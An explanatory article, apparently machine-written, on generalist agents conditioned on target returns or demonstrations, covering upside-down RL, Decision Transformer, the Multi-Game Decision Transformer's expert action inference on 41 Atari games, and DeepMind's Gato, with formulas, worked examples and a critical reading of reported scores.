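# Generalist agents conditioned on returns or prompts across many games and tasks

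## What is a return-conditioned agent?

A generalist agent is a single program, usually one neural network, that can act in many different settings. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, by Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), describes an early example, a single network trained at Google to play 41 games for the old Atari console. *A Generalist Agent*, by Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), describes another, DeepMind's Gato, which plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a robot arm. Both networks learned by predicting the actions in recordings of other agents. When they act, an extra input steers them towards skilled behaviour. For the Google agent this input is a high score, and for Gato it is a demonstration of the task.

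Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment gives back a number called a reward (points in a game, for instance), and the training algorithm changes the agent so that it earns more. A return-conditioned agent is instead trained only to predict which action a recording contains, given how much reward followed. After training, the user asks for a high score through an input that anyone can change between episodes, so it is an open question whether such an agent has goals of its own.

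An episode is one run of a task from start to finish, such as one game. The return at any step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode, so an episode with rewards of 0, 3 and 1 has returns of 4, 4 and 1. A policy is the rule that chooses an action based on what the agent has observed, and here it is a neural network. Offline reinforcement learning means learning to act from a fixed set of recorded episodes, without new trials. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the recorded action without the return as input, so it copies good and bad players alike. A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models. It takes in a sequence of items, called tokens, and learns how much weight to give each earlier token when predicting what comes next.

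### Turning reward into an input

Many reinforcement learning methods train a network to predict how much reward an action will bring, then prefer the actions with the best predictions. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) instead trains a network to take a command such as "get so much reward within so much time" as input and output an action. To make training examples, the algorithm takes any two moments in a past run and adds up the reward the agent collected between them. The agent's action at the earlier moment then counts as a correct response to the command to collect that much reward in that many steps. Every pair of moments can be used, even if the agent's behaviour was clumsy or accidental, so a run of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million examples.

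Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea an exact form. Their policy estimates the probability of an action a, given the state s and a command to collect a return d over the next h steps:

B(a, s, d, h) = P(action = a | state = s, return over the next h steps = d)

In a very small environment, a return-conditioned agent can choose actions by counting. It finds all recorded segments that start in state s, last h steps and yield return d, and computes the fraction that began with action a. When the recordings contain no exact match, a neural network estimates this fraction instead.

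The paper's toy example has four states. From the starting state, action 1 earns 2 points and leads to a second state, where the only move loses 1 point and ends the episode. Action 2 earns 1 point and ends the episode immediately. Suppose the user asks for 1 point in two steps. The only two-step recording from the start that adds up to 1 begins with action 1, so the policy picks action 1 and receives 2 points. The program subtracts this reward from the request, 1 − 2 = −1, and reduces the remaining time by one step. The command is now "−1 in one step", which matches the only move available, and the episode ends with a total of 2 − 1 = 1 point. If the user had asked for 1 point in one step, the same policy would have chosen action 2.

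Srivastava and colleagues trained their agent online. It learned from its best episodes so far, then tried commands for returns somewhat above the average of those episodes, and the new attempts joined the data. Results on four simulated tasks were mixed. The method beat two standard algorithms in a game of dodging fireballs, trailed one of them at landing a spacecraft, and was slow to master a double pendulum. It performed unusually well when all reward was delayed until the last step of each episode, which made the standard algorithms slow, unstable or useless. The commands also affected the agent's behavior. For one trained landing agent, the correlation between requested and obtained returns was about 0.98. *Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators* (Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues, 2025) extends the method so that a command produces the weights of an entire policy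 network.

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, arrived at nearly the same method at the same time, and they explain best why it can work. A poor episode is a bad example of how to win, but it is a perfect example of how to get the score it got. They start from a conventional aim: raise the expected return while staying close to the behaviour in the data. Write p for the distribution of episodes τ and returns Z in the data, and q for the improved distribution. The solution is q(τ, Z) ∝ p(τ, Z) · exp(Z/β), where a smaller β favours high returns more strongly. It splits into two parts:

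q(τ | Z) ∝ p(τ | Z)

q(Z) ∝ p(Z) · exp(Z/β)

The upper line is plain imitation of the actions recorded in episodes with return Z. The lower line shifts the requested returns upwards. All of the improvement over the recordings therefore comes from the choice of Z.

Z can also be an advantage, which measures how much better an action turns out than the agent would be expected to do from the same situation. Kumar and colleagues tried both, and the advantage version did substantially better than the return version on all four of their main benchmark tasks. On fixed recordings from a mediocre policy, the return version did about as well as behavioural cloning, while the advantage version outperformed the policy that produced them. Neither version matched the best reinforcement learning methods of the time.

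Both 2019 teams also ran into the problem that a network can learn to ignore its target. Attaching the target to the observation gave erratic or weaker results. Networks did better when the target multiplied their internal signals, which made it hard to ignore.

The vocabulary has since shifted a little. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026), "reward-conditioned" means that the input specifies which reward function applies, rather than how much reward to collect.

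### The Decision Transformer, step by step

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) kept the request for a return but dropped the time limit, and applied the method to a transformer trained on fixed recordings. Each of its Atari agents learned a single game.

Preparation begins with the returns. For every step t of a recorded episode, a program computes R_t, the reward still to come, and writes the episode as a sequence of returns, states and actions:

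R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …, R_T, s_T, a_T

The order matters because a mask inside the transformer hides later items from earlier positions, so the network predicts a₁ from only R₁ and s₁. Past rewards could not replace returns, since they only measure how well the episode has gone so far and cannot be used to request a result.

The network trains on sequences of K steps, or 3K tokens, with K set to 50 for the game Pong and 30 for the other Atari games. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible action, and the loss is the average of −log P(a_t | returns and states up to t, earlier actions), where a_t is the recorded action. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the loss is the squared error instead. The loss does not favour high returns, so an episode that went badly counts as much as one that went well, provided its low return comes before its actions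 in the sequence. Chen and colleagues also trained the network to predict states and returns, but this did not improve performance.

To act, the network needs a first target return, and in the original method a person chooses it. Chen and colleagues asked for 90 points in Breakout and 20 in Pong, about the best in the recordings, but for 2,500 in Qbert and 1,450 in Seaquest, about five times the best. Asking for too much has become customary: according to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally set the first target above the theoretical maximum. After each action the program subtracts the reward r_t from the target:

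R̂_{t+1} = R̂_t − r_t

Subtracting each reward from the target return keeps the inputs consistent with the training data, where each return equals the previous one minus the reward just received. In Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 lowers the target from 90 to 89.

In Pong, subtracting each reward from the target return can push the target beyond what is achievable. The agent receives +1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses, and the first player to 21 wins, so a target of 20 means a 21–1 victory. If the agent loses the first point, the target rises to 21. If it loses the second as well, the target rises to 22, which is impossible to achieve and therefore never appears in recorded games. Srivastava and colleagues encountered the same effect in their landing task and capped the target at an estimate of the highest achievable return. Chen and colleagues' published pseudocode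 has no such cap.

A small experiment in the same paper shows how requesting a high return can make a network behave better than the recordings it learned from. The task was to find the shortest path through a graph of 20 nodes, where each step lost one point, and the only data were 1,000 random walks. Here the network also learned to predict returns. At each node, the procedure favoured a high return that the network's predictions made reasonably likely, then generated a matching action. The resulting paths came close to the shortest possible, and 15.8% of them were not in the random walks. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer chooses its target returns in a similar way.

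### How to read the scores

Raw points do not compare across games: 77 points is an excellent result in Breakout and a dismal one in Seaquest. Researchers therefore use the human-normalised score, which puts random play at 0% and a human reference player at 100%:

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The Decision Transformer averaged 76.9 points in Breakout, where random play earns 2 and the human reference is 30. Its human-normalized score is therefore (76.9 − 2) / (30 − 2) = 2.675, or 267.5%. On the same scale, it scored 106.1% in Pong, 15.4% in Qbert and 2.5% in Seaquest.

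The mean of these four figures is 98%, which suggests human-level play even though the method scored far below the human in two of the four games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommended the interquartile mean instead, which pools the scores from all games and training runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Applied to the four averages above, it keeps only Pong and Qbert and gives 61%. The median also resists extreme values, but zeros on nearly half the tasks would not change it, and it needs more training runs to give a stable answer. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses the interquartile mean because games such as Breakout, Boxing and Krull would otherwise inflate the average. However, the interquartile mean does not distinguish slight failure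 from complete failure in the bottom quarter of scores.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the return input by training the same network on the same recordings without the returns. This behavioural cloning agent scored 138.9% in Breakout, against 267.5% with returns, and 85.2% in Pong, against 106.1%. The scores in Qbert and Seaquest hardly differed. Each game had only three training runs, and the Breakout results had a spread of nearly 100 percentage points, so the evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. Conservative Q-learning, an offline method that deliberately underestimates the value of unfamiliar actions, scored 104.2% in Qbert, where the Decision Transformer scored 15.4%.

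How much the transformer contributes depends on the task. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) fed goals or rewards to a plain two-layer network and found it competitive with transformers in every group of tasks they tried. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) infers from their results on simulated walking and running that the performance comes from the conditioning. The transformer seems to matter more on Atari, where the Pong score fell from 106.1% to 2.5% when Chen and colleagues cut the history to a single step.

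### Three ways to get expert play from mixed recordings

Most large collections of recordings contain beginners' play as well as experts'. The simplest remedy is to discard the bad episodes and clone the rest. Chen and colleagues compared this approach with their own method, the Decision Transformer. On simulated robot tasks with plentiful data, cloning the best 10% of episodes did about as well, averaging 56.7 to the Decision Transformer's 56.1 on a scale where an expert scores 100. On the small Atari dataset, cloning did poorly, scoring 2.5% in Pong, because too little data was left to learn from. They added that finding the right cut-off requires trials in the environment, which offline learning rules out.

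That objection is now weaker. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, fixed the cut-off at 10% in advance for nine sets of robot recordings in which all reward arrives at the end. Filtered cloning with a small network beat the Decision Transformer on seven of them. The averages, 78.2 and 75.4, differ by less than the spread between training runs, so it is safer to treat the two methods as tied, with filtering needing less compute. Omori and colleagues suggest that when reward comes only at the end, the return conveys little more than whether an episode was good or bad, and filtering already uses that information. A softer variant keeps every episode but gives the better ones more weight, and *Implicit Offline Reinforcement Learning via Supervised Learning* (2022) groups filtering, weighting and return-conditioning as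 one family.

Instead of specifying a target return, the user can place part of a successful episode before the agent's own observations, and the network continues in the same manner. This demonstration also identifies the task, which a target return alone cannot do when several tasks look alike. Reed and colleagues combined demonstrations with data filtering in Gato, which they trained on episodes with at least 80% of the expert's return and prompt with a demonstration by default.

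The network learns from all the recordings, and the target return sets the skill level when the agent acts, so no filter or demonstration is needed. However, someone has to choose a sensible target. A person can try a few values for one game, but Tatematsu and Wachi (2025) point out in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* that this becomes impractical across many tasks. Lee and colleagues, who had 41 games to cover, used the network's own predictions to choose the target.

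## How does one network learn to play 41 Atari games from mixed-quality play?

The Multi-Game Decision Transformer learned from recordings made for an earlier paper. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) trained agents on 60 Atari games and stored every step the agents took. They used DQN (deep Q-network), a trial-and-error method that learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring. They trained five agents from scratch on each game, for 50 million steps each. The recordings therefore start with near-random play and end with the best play DQN achieved.

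Lee and colleagues kept the 46 games in which DQN had learned to play much better than chance, and set five aside to test how well skills carry over to new games. For each of the other 41, they used two of DQN's five training runs. Each run contains 1 million steps of play from each of 50 checkpoints, or successive versions of the agent. That makes 41 × 2 × 50 × 1 million = 4.1 billion steps, which would take more than eight years to play at normal speed.

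They did not filter or rebalance these recordings, for two reasons. Bad play is more varied than good play, so a network may learn more from it about how a game works and what happens after a poor decision. It is also hard to draw a line between expert and non-expert episodes, because skill comes in degrees.

Agarwal and colleagues had already shown that an agent trained only on the archive can outplay the agents that produced it. Their best offline method, trained on one game at a time, beat the fully trained DQN in 49 of 60 games. Whether a single network could do something similar for dozens of games at once was still an open question.

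### From screen to sequence

Each observation is a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels. A program cuts it into 36 square patches, each 14 pixels wide, and every patch becomes one token. The return, the action and the reward follow, one token each:

patch 1, …, patch 36, return, action, reward

Each step therefore takes up 39 tokens, and 4.1 billion steps make almost 160 billion tokens. The network processes four steps at a time, or 156 tokens, which cover about a quarter of a second of play. It has no record of anything earlier in the episode, so it has to infer the state of the game from what is on the screen.

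In the original Decision Transformer, the return came before the observation because a person supplied it. Lee and colleagues moved the return after the observation, so the network can learn to predict from the game screen how much reward the recorded agents went on to collect. This prediction replaces the target that a person used to choose.

The games keep score on very different scales, and the tokens remove most of that difference by reducing every reward to −1, 0 or +1. A return then counts scoring events instead of points, so twenty hits give a return of 20 whether each is worth 10 points or 1,000. All the games share one range of returns, whole numbers from −20 to 100, which covers most of the recordings. But a high return no longer shows whether a policy pursues large rewards or collects small ones.

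No token identifies the game, so the network must recognise it from the picture. Two other multi-game agents are given the game's identity. *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) attaches a learned marker for the current game to the tokens. The network in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) has a separate output layer for each game.

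Training uses ordinary next-token prediction and extends the Decision Transformer's loss to cover returns and rewards as well as actions. The network does not predict the next image, which would need a larger model. A mask hides later items, but patches of the same image can all draw on one another because they have no natural order in time. Small random shifts and rotations of the images add variety. The largest version has 200 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and took eight days to train on 64 of Google's TPU chips.

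### Expert action inference

A network trained this way imitates the whole archive, beginners included. To get consistently good play, Lee and colleagues adapted a technique for steering text generators, in which a classifier judges whether a text has some desired property and the generator favours words that make the property more likely. In their version, the property is that the play is expert. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each return, assuming an expert is playing:

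P(return | expert, history) ∝ P(return | history) × P(expert | return, history)

The trained network supplies the first factor on the right. The second would normally require a classifier trained on examples of expert and non-expert play. Lee and colleagues did not train one. They simply assumed that the probability of expert play rises exponentially with the return R:

P(expert | R, history) ∝ exp(κ · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

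Here R_low is −20, R_high is 100, and κ (kappa) sets how strongly the method favours high returns. They used κ = 10. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

log P(R | expert, history) = log P(R | history) + κ · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low) + constant

The program therefore adds a bonus to the network's log-probability for each possible return. The bonus rises linearly from 0 for a return of −20 to 10 for a return of 100, so each extra unit of return raises the relative probability by about 9%, and roughly eight units double it. The paper's main text writes the bonus as κR, without the rescaling, but the rescaled form in the pseudocode is the one that makes sense. With κ = 10, the unscaled bonus would multiply the relative probability by about 22,000 for every unit of return, and the network's own estimate would hardly matter.

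An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the network considers only three returns possible from the current screen: 20, 60 and 100.

| Return | Network's probability | Bonus | Multiplier (e to the bonus) | Probability × multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.900 | 3.33 | 28 | 25.2 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 0.099 | 6.67 | 786 | 77.8 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 10.00 | 22,026 | 22.0 | 0.18 |

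The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, about 125. Most recorded agents went on to collect 20 from a screen like this one, but the program now usually picks 60 as the target. It picks 100 less often, despite the larger bonus, because the network gives that return such a low probability. If the network had given 100 a probability of one in 100,000, the new probability would be only about 0.2%. The method therefore favors targets that are high but plausible, which matters because an implausible target can make a return-conditioned policy play badly.

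After sampling a return, the program samples an action that fits it. In the example, suppose the recorded agents fired 10% of the time before a return of 20, 70% before a return of 60, and 90% before a return of 100. Plain imitation weights these figures by the network's original probabilities for the returns, so it would fire about 16% of the time. With the new probabilities, the agent fires a little over 60% of the time. Both methods choose from the same actions and differ only in how much weight they give the better episodes.

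The formula has the same form as the one Kumar, Peng and Levine derived in 2019, but here the program applies it at every step of the game. It recalculates the distribution from the network's estimate for the current screen, so it doesn't need to subtract rewards from a target fixed at the start. If the agent loses a life and its prospects worsen, the next target can fall.

When the program samples returns and actions, it leaves out the least likely options, with a cut-off at the 85th percentile. Lee and colleagues also tried a version without κ, which draws 128 returns from the network's predictions and keeps the highest. This version worked about as well, with slightly different sampling settings. The exact form of the assumed classifier is therefore probably not critical, as long as the method favours returns towards the upper end of what the network predicts.

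Xu and Lee (2022), in *Training Generalist Agents with Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, describe this as an "optimality bias" that they add when the agent plays, so it does not change the training. The same trained network can play with a strong bias, a weak one or none. Tatematsu and Wachi later kept the multi-game network and proposed a different way to choose its targets.

### Scores on the training games

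The 200-million-parameter network reached an interquartile mean of 126% of the human score on its 41 training games, while the recordings average 101%. The table shows how much the results vary from game to game. The behavioural cloning agent is the same transformer without returns, and the online DQN is a single network that learned all 41 games by trial and error. The human scores come from *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes*.

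| Game | Multi-Game Decision Transformer | Behavioural cloning | Online multi-game DQN | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 3,105,342 | 4,238 | 976,030 | 29,028 |
| Breakout | 291 | 186 | 33 | 30 |
| Asterix | 14,706 | 5,163 | 2,949 | 8,503 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 15,563 | 4,363 | 29,383 | 22,736 |
| Seaquest | 5,174 | 1,176 | 1,415 | 42,055 |
| Bank Heist | 5 | 63 | 1,070 | 753 |
| Video Pinball | 1,008 | 1,141 | 85,351 | 17,668 |

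Although its interquartile mean is 126%, the agent beats the human reference in only 19 of the 40 games for which human scores are available, and its median over those games is 78.2%. Human scores are missing for the 41st game, Road Runner, at which the agent excels. Leaving it out lowers the interquartile mean to 111.8%, because the best game still being averaged moves into the discarded upper quarter. The figure for the recordings also falls, from 101% to 93.5%. This one game therefore makes a large difference to the agent's lead over its data, which shrinks from 25 percentage points to 18.

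The comparison with behavioural cloning is the cleanest evidence for expert action inference, because the two agents share their architecture, data and test conditions. Lee and colleagues count 31 wins out of 41 for the Multi-Game Decision Transformer. It is ahead in 35 games on their list of average raw scores, though sometimes by almost nothing, as in Amidar (101.5 to 101.0). By either count, conditioning on a high return helps in most games. The gains are largest where cloning does badly. The score more than quadruples in Seaquest and rises from about 4,000 points to 3 million in Atlantis. But conditioning on a high return can also lower the score, as in Bank Heist, where cloning scores 63 and the return-conditioned agent scores 5.

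Exceeding the recordings' average score is a modest achievement, since that average includes beginners' play. For a harder test, Lee and colleagues compared the agent's three best episodes in each game with the single best score in the training data. The agent scored much higher in a number of games. Using its three best episodes favors the agent, but the best score in the training data was selected from thousands of episodes per game, which gave far more chances for a lucky score.

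Agents that specialise in one game still did better overall. Among agents that play every game, the online DQN came second to the Multi-Game Decision Transformer but beat it in 13 of the 41 games. Later work still compares generalists with specialists. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), which trains one model on 26 Atari games by trial and error, uses separately trained single-game models as its upper bound.

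Lee and colleagues also tested conservative Q-learning, with poor results, which they attributed to instability in how such methods learn. But within months, *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* reported 114.1% on the 40 games with a modified version, scaled Q-learning, against 111.8% for the Multi-Game Decision Transformer. It used a different type of image network and had fewer than half as many parameters. With recordings this good, the two approaches perform about equally well.

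The transformer architecture and the conditioning on returns both contributed to the agent's scores. Lee and colleagues replaced the transformer with a convolutional network, an older design for processing images, and kept the conditioning on returns. Scores fell, but they stayed above those of conservative Q-learning with the same type of network.

### Is the weak play worth keeping?

Lee and colleagues tested whether an agent meant to imitate only the better episodes could be trained without the rest. Using a smaller version of the network with 40 million parameters, they trained both a cloning agent and a Decision Transformer on the top 10% of episodes in each game. This filtering improved the cloning agent, but the Decision Transformer did better with the full data. Trained on the full data, it also beat the cloning agent trained on only the best episodes.

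The two methods performed about equally well on the robot tasks in the previous section, probably because those tasks gave all their reward at the end. Most Atari games give points throughout, and an episode that ends badly can still contain long stretches of useful play. However, Lee and colleagues tried only one cut-off, which kept just 10% of the episodes. Their experiment shows that the weaker episodes help, but not how much of the benefit comes from seeing mistakes and how much from having more examples.

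More recent work on world models, networks that predict how a game will unfold, suggests why variety in the training data might matter. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) reports that purely random play never reaches the later stages of games such as Hero, Frostbite and Qbert. A model trained on recordings of a single expert that always plays the same way typically breaks down as soon as the agent strays from the expert's path. A game-playing policy has a similar problem, because its own small errors lead it into situations that an expert would have avoided.

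Weak play helps the Multi-Game Decision Transformer only alongside strong play, though. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* reports results for training on the first 20% of each DQN run, before the agents had become good. These early recordings have an interquartile mean of 51%. After training on them, the 200-million-parameter Decision Transformer scored 30.6%, below the recordings themselves, and its Breakout score was 39 instead of 291. Scaled Q-learning reached 77.8% from the same data.

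Both methods used the same recordings, so the smaller quantity of data cannot explain that gap. A method that estimates the value of each action can combine a good opening from one episode with a good ending from another. Return-conditioning relies on whole stretches of play that led to a high return, and the early recordings contain few of them. Expert action inference is therefore best understood as a way to find expertise already in the data.

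Cheng and colleagues found a similar advantage for learned values. Their agent predicts both future images and the value of each action, and searches a few steps ahead before it moves. Trained on 15 games with a tenth of the usual recordings, it reached 78.9% of human performance and beat earlier large offline methods by 71.4% on average.

### Limits of the tests

The DQN agents that produced the recordings learned with sticky actions, meaning that at each step the game had a 25% chance of ignoring the agent's choice and repeating its previous action. Lee and colleagues switched this off when they tested their own agent, to reduce the variation between episodes. Their agent therefore had more reliable controls than the agents it learned from, which makes its lead over the recordings look somewhat larger than it should.

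This effect is probably small. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), which recommended sticky actions as a standard, compared several methods with and without them on five games. With sticky actions, DQN's average scores changed by at most 11%, and rose slightly in two of the games. A program that searched for one good sequence of actions and replayed it fell from 6,909 points to 308 in Asterix. Sticky actions are mainly meant to expose this kind of memorisation. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer probably relies on it much less, because it learned from games in which the same choices did not always have the same result. Testing the agent with sticky actions would settle the question. The comparison with behavioural cloning does not have this problem, since both agents played under the same conditions.

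Random variation in training is another source of doubt. Lee and colleagues trained the largest network only once because of the cost. They trained the 40-million-parameter version five times with different random starting points, and its interquartile mean averaged 95%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the largest network varies by a similar amount, chance alone is unlikely to explain its 25-point lead over the recordings. The smaller version did not exceed the recordings on average, so the evidence that a network can do so comes from a single training run.

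The choice of games also made the task easier. Lee and colleagues left out the games that DQN had failed to learn, so the 126% figure applies only to games where the network had reasonably competent play to learn from. All 41 games have images of the same size and share one set of 18 joystick and button actions. The network had to learn what each action does in each game, but it never had to control a different kind of body or produce a different kind of output. Xu and Lee therefore described their work as complementary to DeepMind's Gato, which learned from a much wider range of environments, while their own agent learned from a wide range of skill levels.

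## How does Gato pick out a task and an expert's way of doing it?

Gato turns camera images, sentences and joint angles into captions, button presses and robot movements. Its 604 training tasks include Atari games, block stacking, mazes and making simulated bodies walk. Reed and colleagues gathered about 63 million recorded episodes of control tasks, or roughly 1.5 trillion tokens, and added web text, captioned images and questions about pictures.

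Gato's design resembles the Decision Transformer's, but the main Gato model never receives a target return. Its skill comes from the choice of training episodes, and a demonstration indicates which task to perform.

### One stream of tokens

A program converts every kind of data into tokens:

| Data | Conversion | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words and parts of words from a fixed vocabulary | 0 to 31,999 |
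| Button presses and other whole numbers | One token per value | 0 to 1,023 |
| Joint angles, torques and other continuous values | 1,024 equal bins between −1 and 1 | 32,000 to 33,023 |
| Images | Patches of 16 by 16 pixels, row by row | None (a small image network processes each patch) |

Continuous readings such as joint angles can fall outside the range from −1 to 1, so the program first compresses them:

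F(x) = sign(x) · log(100·|x| + 1) / log(100·256 + 1)

A reading of 1 becomes 0.45, 10 becomes 0.68 and 100 becomes 0.91, which preserves fine distinctions between small values. Actions already lie between −1 and 1, so Gato doesn't rescale them. A torque (turning force) of 0.5, for example, falls into bin 768 and becomes token 32,768.

Button presses use the same token numbers as the first 1,024 entries of the text vocabulary, so the network has to infer from the preceding tokens whether to output text or a button press.

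Each time step lists what the agent observed, then a separator, then what it did:

text, image patches, other readings, separator, action

Rewards and returns appear nowhere in this sequence. Reed and colleagues recorded the rewards, but used them to choose episodes.

### What the network learns to predict

The loss covers only text and recorded actions:

loss = −Σ m_l · log P(token l | all earlier tokens)

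The mask m_l is 1 for text and actions, and 0 for images and other readings. The network therefore takes a robot's camera images as input but learns to predict only the robot's next actions. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer also learns to predict returns and rewards.

Leaving observation prediction out of the training loss may make an agent somewhat less skilled. In *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) built JAT, a smaller, open agent modeled on Gato. On six tasks, adding a lightly weighted loss for predicting the next observation raised JAT's score from 94.5% to 99.1% of the expert's. A heavier weight seemed to hinder learning.

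Gato's transformer has 1.2 billion parameters in 24 layers. Reed and colleagues kept it small enough to control a robot in real time, and also trained two smaller versions to study the effect of size. Training took about four days and a million steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The sequences were random excerpts, because most episodes are far too long to fit in one.

Reed and colleagues sampled roughly equally from each domain, regardless of its size. The 51 standard Atari games make up less than 0.1% of the control tokens but 9.5% of the training sequences, so the network trains on those recordings about 40 times. It trains on only a small fraction of the largest datasets.

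### Where the expertise comes from

Most of the simulated recordings come from specialist agents that were still learning, so they include poor play. The 80% filter removes most of it. Reed and colleagues defined the expert return for a task as the best average over any run of W consecutive episodes:

expert return = max over j of (R_j + R_{j+1} + … + R_{j+W−1}) / W

Here R_j is the return of episode j, and W is a tenth of the episodes or 1,000, whichever is smaller. Averaging over a long run prevents a single lucky episode from setting the standard. If an agent's best 1,000 games in a row averaged 500 points, every game with at least 400 points would stay in the data.

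This filter probably removed more than nine in ten Atari episodes. Reed and colleagues recorded about 20,000 episodes per game, but they list only 63,400 in the training data for all 51 games, or about 1,240 each. Gato learns from the remaining good play by plain behavioural cloning.

"Expert" here means the best performance that one agent could sustain. In seven of the 51 Atari games, the recorded agents played worse than the average human, and a network that copies them has no better play to learn from.

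### Where the task comes from

Filtering does not help when several tasks look the same. In Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, every task has the same arm, controls and observation format, so the first observation may not show whether the arm should reach for an object or push it. Gato receives no task label, so Reed and colleagues used prompt conditioning.

During Gato's training, a prompt precedes 25% of the sequences. Each prompt is an excerpt from an episode by the same specialist agent on the same task. Half of the prompts come from the end of the episode and can act as a goal, because they often show the finished result, such as one block on top of another. The other half come from random points in the episode.

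The network learns to use the prompt only as far as it helps predict the next actions, because the loss has no separate term for following a demonstration. Since 75% of the sequences have no prompt, the network also learns to act without one.

To run Gato, the program starts a sequence with tokens from a successful demonstration, by default the first 1,024, and adds the agent's first observation. The network then produces an action one token at a time. The program converts these tokens into a button press or a set of torques, sends the result to the game or robot, and adds the next observation to the sequence. This cycle repeats until the episode ends.

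The default prompt shows the start of an expert's episode, so in a long task it may not include the goal. It also covers very little time when the observations contain images. One step of simulated block stacking takes about 158 tokens, so 1,024 tokens cover six or seven steps, or a third of a second of a 20-second episode.

A prompt of this length would fill the context by itself. Reed and colleagues therefore found it useful to add a memory when Gato acts, though they had not used it in training. The memory carries over some of the network's internal results from earlier parts of the sequence.

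The real robot needed a new command every 0.05 seconds, which left too little time to process a long context. Reed and colleagues therefore cut the context to a single step, which left no room for a demonstration. The arm didn't need one because every stacking episode in its training data had the same goal of putting the red block on the blue one. They had kept only successful episodes for this task, so the robot learned it through filtered imitation.

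Reed and colleagues conditioned on returns in one experiment. When they trained Gato further on stacking particular sets of blocks, they stopped restricting the data to successful attempts and gave the network each episode's normalised return. They did this to match an earlier study's set-up, so the experiment does not show whether return-conditioning works better than filtering.

### How well it performed

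Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of its 604 tasks, on a scale where random play scores 0% and the specialist agent for the task scores 100%. Gato had trained on all of these tasks, so the result shows how many skills one network can hold but is little evidence of how it would do on new ones.

In Atari, Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 games and scored more than twice the human average in 11. Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, and it beat the average human in all 44 games whose recordings contained better-than-human play. Cloning filtered episodes can therefore produce strong Atari play, so Gato's lower scores must have another cause. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger network might close the gap. But the Atari-only agent also spent all its training on these games, so the comparison does not show whether Gato lacked capacity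 or Atari training.

Gato also came close to some specialists. In BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, it scored 75% on the hardest level. Two published agents trained only on that level, with a million demonstrations, scored 77% and 90%.

Reed and colleagues compared Gato on a real robot with a specialist agent that had learned only block stacking, also by cloning successful episodes. Both had to stack five sets of shapes that were not in their training data. Gato succeeded in 24.5% of attempts on the first set, compared with 23% for the specialist, 50.5% compared with 39.3% on the third, and 66.5% compared with 66% on the fifth. With 200 attempts per set, chance could easily explain the differences on the first and fifth sets. Learning hundreds of other tasks had not made Gato clearly worse at stacking.

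Language was a weak point for Gato in 2022, and its replies were often superficial or false even in hand-picked conversations. General-purpose models have since become far more capable. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) describes current ones, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, as able to reason, use tools and carry out tasks with many steps.

### How much does the prompt contribute?

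A demonstration can show the agent which of several similar tasks it faces. Without one, the network may treat its own early actions as evidence about the task and continue with the wrong one, a problem known as self-delusion. Reed and colleagues did not report how much Gato's scores on its training tasks depend on the prompt, though preliminary tests with different kinds of prompt gave very similar results.

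JAT runs without prompts, so comparing it with Gato gives indirect evidence of what prompts do. In Atari, where the screen identifies the game, JAT averaged 31.1% of the expert's score and Gato 30.9%. In Meta-World, where tasks look alike, JAT averaged 62.8% and Gato 87.0%. We would expect this pattern if demonstrations help with ambiguous tasks. However, JAT is also a sixth of Gato's size, and the two teams measured scores against different experts.

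Gallouédec and colleagues tested the effect of this ambiguity by training one network on ten Meta-World tasks without prompts or rewards. Its interquartile mean was 97.6% of the expert's score, and they concluded that prompting is often unnecessary because the starting positions usually reveal the task. But the interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of scores, where the scores from a few badly ambiguous tasks would fall. The plain average showed a larger loss, which they traced to tasks that the agent often failed because it could not identify them. Prompts therefore seem to matter a lot for a few tasks and very little for most.

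In early tests on unfamiliar environments, Reed and colleagues found that prompting Gato gave no significant gain over running it without a prompt, so they had to train the network further to teach it each held-out task. They blamed Gato's short context, which often holds only a few steps of a demonstration.

Later agents support this explanation. *REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) searches the demonstrations for the 19 recorded moments most similar to the current one and gives the network only those. The agent can play unfamiliar games without further training, although it has about a ninth of Gato's parameters.

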